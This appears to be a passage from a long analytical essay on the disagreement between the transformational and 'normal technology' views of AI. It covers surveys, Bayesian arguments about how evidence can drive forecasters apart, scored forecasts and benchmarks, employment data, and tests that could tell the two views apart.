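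Unfamiliarity is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of that correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field gave each participant a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, and found no clear effect on opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views.

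The groups in the survey disagreed partly about the technology itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 3.57 to the claim that existing methods can produce AGI, while academics gave 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. This disagreement is largely empirical, though social selection may have exaggerated it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, came from the fellowship programme in which he ran the survey.

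### Taking arguments apart

The study of podcast guests by Koçak and colleagues is the strongest evidence for the empirical explanation, because they traced most disagreements about existential risk and jobs to causes and forecasts rather than values. They also found that this didn't simply reflect what the guests talked about most. In arguments about existential risk, current facts made up 38.6% of the premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up only 10.7% of the premises, less than half their share of the root disagreements.

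Some values might still be hidden, since people often don't state them. The language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of what a speaker said. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, which is reassuring about the summaries. The method did find many clashes over values in the debate about AI companions, such as whether comfort from an artificial friend is worth as much as comfort from a real one, so it can evidently detect such clashes when guests express them.

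Koçak and colleagues also cite the institute's adversarial collaboration as independent confirmation that moral conflict isn't the cause. This is weaker support than they suggest, because none of the four explanations in that study was about moral values.

Optimists and pessimists about jobs often reached compatible conclusions. When the models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs on existential risk were incompatible, compared with only 37% of those on jobs. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether the labour market will correct itself, and whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent policy. Evidence could help with the first two disagreements but not much with the third.

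The researchers describe the jobs debate as one between "continuity" and "rupture". Seventeen guests argued that automation moves people from routine tasks to higher-level work, as it has before. Some pessimists replied that AI extends automation to thinking itself, so the old pattern won't repeat. This is almost the same as the dispute between the normal-technology and transformational views.

### Two days in search of a disagreement

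The two best-known camps have also looked directly for the crux of their disagreement. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, hosted a workshop attended by Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find almost none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of a joint statement by the two camps, which Asterisk published that November.

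The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. None of the authors expected it before 2029, but they differed much more about later decades. The *AI 2027* authors thought strong AGI would probably arrive within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

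The authors did agree on one crux. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade. They don't expect that to happen, because they think AI would first have to learn from use in the real world.

The two camps expected to see the same things for years because the *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were then between 2030 and 2035. Anyone who expects a break in 2033 will forecast a fairly ordinary 2027, so the dispute need not be philosophical. By November 2026 the *AI 2027* group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a second workshop would probably have found a strong near-term disagreement. Whether the next few years can test the two theories depends on the dates their supporters give.

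The authors wrote that they were working together on ways to tell early on which future was arriving. A commenter asked what observable evidence from the next two or three years would do most to change each side's mind. The workshop participants had spent two days trying to answer a similar question.

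## How far new data can settle the dispute

Two people can see the same evidence, both reason correctly, and end up further apart. Suppose one gives a break in history a 50% chance and the other gives it 1%. Then something happens that is three times as likely if a break is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by three, which takes the first to 75% and the second to 2.9%. Both estimates have risen, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 72.

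| Likelihood ratio | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.3% | 25 points |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 49 points |
| 3 | 75% | 2.9% | 72 points |
| 10 | 91% | 9.2% | 82 points |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 49 points |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 9 points |

The gap grows until the likelihood ratio is about ten, and only very strong evidence closes it. That evidence can come from several events, since seven independent pieces with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of more than 2,000. But independent pieces are hard to find. If one new model raises the scores on seven tests, the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

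Evidence *against* a break immediately brings the two people's estimates closer together, because the first person's estimate starts much higher and has more room to drop. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median pair would likewise have converged only if METR had found nothing alarming.

When both views predict the same thing, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and seeing it happen barely changes anyone's beliefs. Suppose an event has a 95% chance on one view and a 90% chance on the other. Seeing the event moves someone who was 50% confident in the first view to 51%, and leaves someone who was 1% confident at about 1%. Even a large amount of excellent data about AI can therefore be almost useless for settling this dispute.

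### When more data doesn't bring agreement

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people start with different priors and observe the same data indefinitely, their predictions about all future data will eventually merge, provided neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Mathematicians call this condition *absolute continuity*. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out the theorem.

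The condition rules out certainty. If someone gives a break a probability of exactly zero, it stays at zero whatever the data, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who is completely sure that a break is coming will not change their mind either. Fisher and Severini's strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, so the theorem would not apply to them if they mean this literally. The theorem also sets no deadline, which limits its use to a government that has to make a decision by next year.

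The theorem is also limited to predictions of future data, and people can agree on those while disagreeing about what the data mean. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how the evidence relates to the truth can leave two people with substantially different beliefs after they have seen unlimited data.

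For example, suppose two people both expect AI to set a record on some test in about 80% of months if a break is coming, and in about 40% if it isn't. After many years, it has set a record in 60% of months. The first person thinks a break could easily produce fewer records than expected, and the second thinks ordinary progress could easily produce more. They now agree that AI will set a record in about 60% of future months, as Blackwell and Dubins would predict, but another thousand months of data wouldn't help them decide whether a break is coming.

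Past a certain point, more of the same evidence makes people doubt it. One example in the 2016 paper is weapons inspection. Finding nuclear residue at one site is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and finding it at three looks conclusive. But if inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

Higher benchmark scores alone can't settle how large the gap is between doing well on tests and being useful. In their joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning that they don't measure the ability people care about. As AI passes one test after another, someone with this view can reasonably conclude that the tests were easier than the work. The *AI 2027* forecasters agree that there is a gap, but they think it is smaller, and they consider some tests important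 evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. To measure the gap, researchers have to compare a model's scores with what it does at work.

The theorem about disagreement describes only what can happen, so it doesn't make the dispute hopeless. Acemoglu and colleagues found that agreement is fragile when people allow a fair chance of very surprising data, and sturdier when they treat such data as extremely improbable. They also found that when uncertainty is slight, beliefs converge for a long time before they drift apart, so people who need to agree only for the next few years may never notice the later divergence.

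### How the forecasts have scored

By late 2026, many forecasts about AI had reached their target dates. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of experts and superforecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

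| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
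| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median of a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It was off by about 28 years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, although he was more bullish than most of the panel. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

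Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd reckons that anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast quite well.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is hardly a neutral judge. A survey that scored forecasts made at the start of 2025 found smaller errors. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) notes that they were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering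 test, where they expected 88% and the best model reached 81%. The large errors came mostly in 2026, especially in mathematics.

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the measures they could check had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario; they later revised the figure to about 75%. Progress slower than *AI 2027* predicted could still be faster than nearly everyone else expected.

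### Scores from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a more direct test, because two groups answered the same questions before ChatGPT was released. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

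| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters were more surprised every time. The last column is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' expectations about AI progress. The four results are far from independent, since better language models explain most of each one, so the combined ratio is much lower than the product of the four, which is about 65. A ratio of 65 would be enough to move someone from 1% to 40%. The ratios also measure only how well each group predicted test scores, and someone could predict those perfectly and still be wrong about how AI would affect society.

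Over all 38 questions the experts had no such advantage. The two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. More awkwardly, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about extinction. A reader who hoped to find out which side is better at forecasting and then trust its long-term view gets no help from this tournament. (The next set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.)

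The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were. So forecasters don't underestimate every technology. Hydrogen and carbon capture require someone to fund and build large plants, whereas a better language model reaches users as soon as a company releases it.

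### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is unusual because it describes each year as a story. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected chatbots to learn to write "notes to self" before answering, roughly as reasoning models do, and then to run for longer in "bureaucracies", which people now call teams of agents. He foresaw the American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. Kokotajlo says he reasoned about the obvious next step each time and got a little lucky with the exact years.

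In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reviewer graded 35 of the forecast's claims about the years up to 2024. Nineteen were completely right and seven completely wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect of a story in which each year builds on the last.

His worst mistakes were about people. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, automated censorship, and an internet so divided that liberals and conservatives would use separate technology. Not much of this happened. He says he was wrong partly because many technology companies seemed in 2021 to be using moderation to favour the left, and he expected that to continue, but the trend soon reversed. He isn't certain how wrong he was, since people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

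Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track. But *AI 2027* also predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by the middle of 2026, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete. Nardo thinks people forecast AI's abilities well by extending straight lines on graphs, even when the result sounded like science fiction. No such graph exists for how voters will react to job losses, or whether America and China will negotiate.

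This helps the normal-technology view less than it first appears to, because Kokotajlo's forecasts about adoption were generally, if anything, too cautious. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, which was too few, and that AI would not have affected economic growth by then. He did poorly at predicting which social effects AI would have.

Kokotajlo expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did. This resembles the tournament's errors about hydrogen and carbon capture, and Collier raised with him the common suspicion that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that he used to believe this but now considers it a myth. His own record gives him some support, since the factories were the only clear case of this mistake, but they are also the most important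 case if AI needs many more chips to keep improving.

### What AI can do and what it has changed

AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to most jobs, because computers can check proofs more easily than they can check most other work. Progress on ordinary paid work is more relevant to the economy.

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

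Epoch AI got a less favorable result when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that on every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. When Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard, Fable averaged 82% and Astra averaged 65%.

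Those two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart at work. This gap is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about construct validity. It is weaker evidence that AI will stay below the standard. An average of 82% may be close to good enough, or the last 18% may be the hardest part, as it was for self-driving cars, and one round of grading can't show which.

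Someone with the transformational view will argue that if AI can go from completing 2.5% of freelance projects to 41.3% in 13 months, it may soon complete the projects it still fails, and that employment will be affected once it completes most of them. But a freelance project arrives with a description of what the client wants, so the index leaves out the work of specifying the project. Those with the normal-technology view will emphasize this omission, since Narayanan expects that part of the job to grow. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI seldom speeds up the bottlenecks in a workflow, because earlier software has already taken most of the easy gains.

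The rise in the index gives Acemoglu more reason to change his mind than it gives Narayanan, because Acemoglu's low estimate depends on what AI can do. Narayanan would learn more from how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers, which the index doesn't measure.

Employment figures have begun to change, but they do not establish why. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in America than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

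AI is unlikely to have started the fall. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganised anything around it. Interest rates had also risen steeply, and technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. AI may well explain more of the later gap. But people on both sides of the dispute would expect hiring to decline first, since a company can leave a post empty more easily than it can dismiss someone. They disagree about how far the decline will go and how soon new kinds of work will replace the jobs lost.

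Todd wrote in October that AI had not yet had a large effect on growth or employment, and that he and most other forecasters had expected this. Kokotajlo had expected it too. The lack of a large effect in 2026 is therefore about as likely under their views as under the sceptics'. Sceptics can fairly cite it against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now, but it does little to show that their own forecast for the next ten years is right.

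### Predictions that have come due

The two camps have made a few predictions specific enough to check. In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps expected that in early 2029 people would still be "basically employed to do most things" and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

The second prediction failed for mathematics within a year. The word "independently" is debatable, since Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months before it proved the Riemann hypothesis, and people still chose which problems to attempt. But a scientist who works alone to solve a problem their supervisor suggested has usually made an independent discovery, and most of OpenAI's October results came about that way. The prediction may still hold for laboratory sciences, because AI would have to plan experiments and get someone to run them. The first prediction looks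 safe for now, because people are still employed to do most things.

Both camps signed the statement, so its failure counts against both, though probably not equally. The *AI 2027* signatories wrote that they agreed "only barely", and had median dates for strong AGI as early as 2030. Neither camp published probabilities for early discoveries, but if, to invent figures, the *AI 2027* signatories privately gave them a 40% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor gave them 10%, such discoveries would favour the transformational view by 4 to 1.

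The statement also says that none of its authors would be "that surprised" if AI in 2029 couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. This isn't a prediction that AI will fail, so they wouldn't be wrong if it succeeded.

#### Forecasting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor make a bolder prediction of their own, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction applies especially to teams of people using simple automated tools, who they think already forecast nearly as accurately as the randomness of events allows.

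The forecasting site Metaculus has been testing something close to this by comparing its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
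| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026 the professional forecasters' lead over the bots was far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's own test in July, the accuracy of several models was likewise statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

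Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares today's AI with forecasts people made in 2024. The objection is fair for ForecastBench, since people might also have improved, for instance by using AI. It doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same season. Good Judgment also complained, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the institute's summary of its February panel survey made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI forecasting than the full results did.

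Some people have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought they were close, and noted that bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition. He has been working with a company that makes one of these bots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, believes AIs already compete at that level. He met one founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. But founders whose AI lost money have less reason to tell him about it, and a trader can also profit by being faster, without forecasting better.

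Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since a tie isn't a meaningful win for AI. The next few seasons will be more informative than the last six. If human teams are near the limit, the bots should stop improving at about the professionals' level. If the limit is much further away, as Alexander's argument about evolution implies, the bots should keep improving and surpass the professionals. The results will no longer test the prediction if the human teams start using the bots, because Narayanan and Kapoor count tools as part of human ability, and a team that uses a superhuman forecaster is very unlikely to lose to one.

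#### Persuasion

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is much harder to check, because an experimenter can't ethically talk people into ruining themselves. Cases of "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions while talking to chatbots, suggest that AI can have a powerful hold on some users, but they don't show that it does better than a skilled human manipulator would with the same hours of access.

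Kokotajlo had expected AI to change many people's political views by now, and told Collier that he was probably wrong. But he thinks outsiders are using the wrong test when they check whether chatbots give partisan answers, because a company that wanted to influence its users would do it too subtly to notice in a single reply. If he is right, the lack of obvious persuasion is only weak evidence that none is happening, and better evidence would have to come from inside the companies.

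### Should a breakthrough count?

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a leap, and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange. Their framework predicts slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so they argued that people shouldn't accept it because of one weak model, or reject it if a breakthrough were announced the next day.

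They deserve credit for applying the rule in both directions. They also saw GPT-5 as a different kind of success, because OpenAI had focused on making a product people could use. AI has had several breakthroughs since then, and the rule has become much more convenient for them.

In Bayesian terms, they are claiming that a breakthrough has a likelihood ratio of 1. That may be about right for a model that does better on a test, if the test has little to do with how firms work. It can't be right for every breakthrough, because they also wrote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so anything that makes self-improvement more likely also makes it more likely that they are wrong.

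Suppose that the normal-technology view has a 50% chance of being wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and a 10% chance otherwise. If self-improvement has a 10% chance of happening, the view has a 14% chance of being wrong. Now a breakthrough raises the chance of self-improvement to 40%, and the chance that the view is wrong goes up to 26%:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

The exact numbers don't matter much. The breakthrough should count a little against the view as long as the first figure is higher than the second and nothing else about the breakthrough is reassuring. METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's research is a better candidate for this kind of evidence than any theorem.

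In July 2026 Narayanan told his audience that no milestone companies might achieve in the lab "will suddenly put us all out of work". He could be right that the change won't be sudden and still have to revise his timetable. He and Kapoor have said that their view would have failed if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use to anyone who had relied on their view.

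An earlier sign could come from their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which they plan to turn into a warning system that would show when agents cross a threshold of capability in a particular field. They consider such a threshold necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and wrote that crossing it would put much more stress on their claims about slow adoption. This is a good test because their view could easily fail it. If agents reached the threshold in accounting, for example, and accounting firms looked much the same five years later, their view would have passed. If most firms had replaced their junior staff within a year, they would have very little room left to argue that adoption lags behind capability.

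### Observations that could separate the two views

The most useful observations are those to which the two camps would assign very different probabilities. The list below is inferred from what each camp has written, and neither has endorsed it.

| Observation | Transformational view | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|
| Time from AI becoming reliable at a kind of work to most firms reorganising around it | A year or two, or new firms replace the old | A decade or more |
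| Pace of AI progress once AI does nearly all research tasks | Rises several-fold and keeps rising | Rises moderately, as people decide what to work on |
| AI forecasters against trained human teams | AI pulls well ahead | AI levels off near the best teams |
| What a person adds to an AI's work | Less each year, then nothing, as in chess | Still a lot, though different work |
| Firms run almost entirely by AI | They take customers from ordinary firms | They stay rare, or laws forbid them |
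| Time to build factories or approve drugs | Falls sharply once AI is far more capable | Falls slowly, for reasons outside AI |

The evidence in the first row has an advantage over national employment figures because researchers can study one occupation at a time instead of waiting for the whole economy to change. In an early example from 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, but that favours the normal-technology view only if AI became good enough to replace them in the meantime. Researchers therefore need to measure AI's reliability as well as jobs, or they can't tell whether change was slow because adoption was slow or because the AI was poor.

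Whether the fifth row can be tested depends on politics. If governments ban firms without people, the absence of such firms won't show how well they would have competed. A single country that allowed them would provide better evidence than several that banned them.

Most of these observations will also shift opinion much more if a dramatic event happens than if it doesn't. Suppose the transformational view implies a 40% chance that, by 2030, firms in some large occupation will have replaced most of their staff within two years of AI becoming reliable enough, and the normal-technology view implies a 2% chance. If that happens, the ratio is 20, which moves the person who began at 50% to 95% and the one who began at 1% to 17%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is about 0.6, and they move to 38% and 0.6%. Sceptics may therefore need many quiet years to convince a believer.

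To calculate any of these ratios, each side must write down a probability before the result is known. METR's November study was informative partly because the AI Futures Project's model had already given such a rapid acceleration less than a 4% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor seldom attach probabilities to their claims, but even people who reject distant scenarios can give odds on nearer-term questions, such as whether the bots will beat Metaculus's professionals by a clear margin before the end of 2028.
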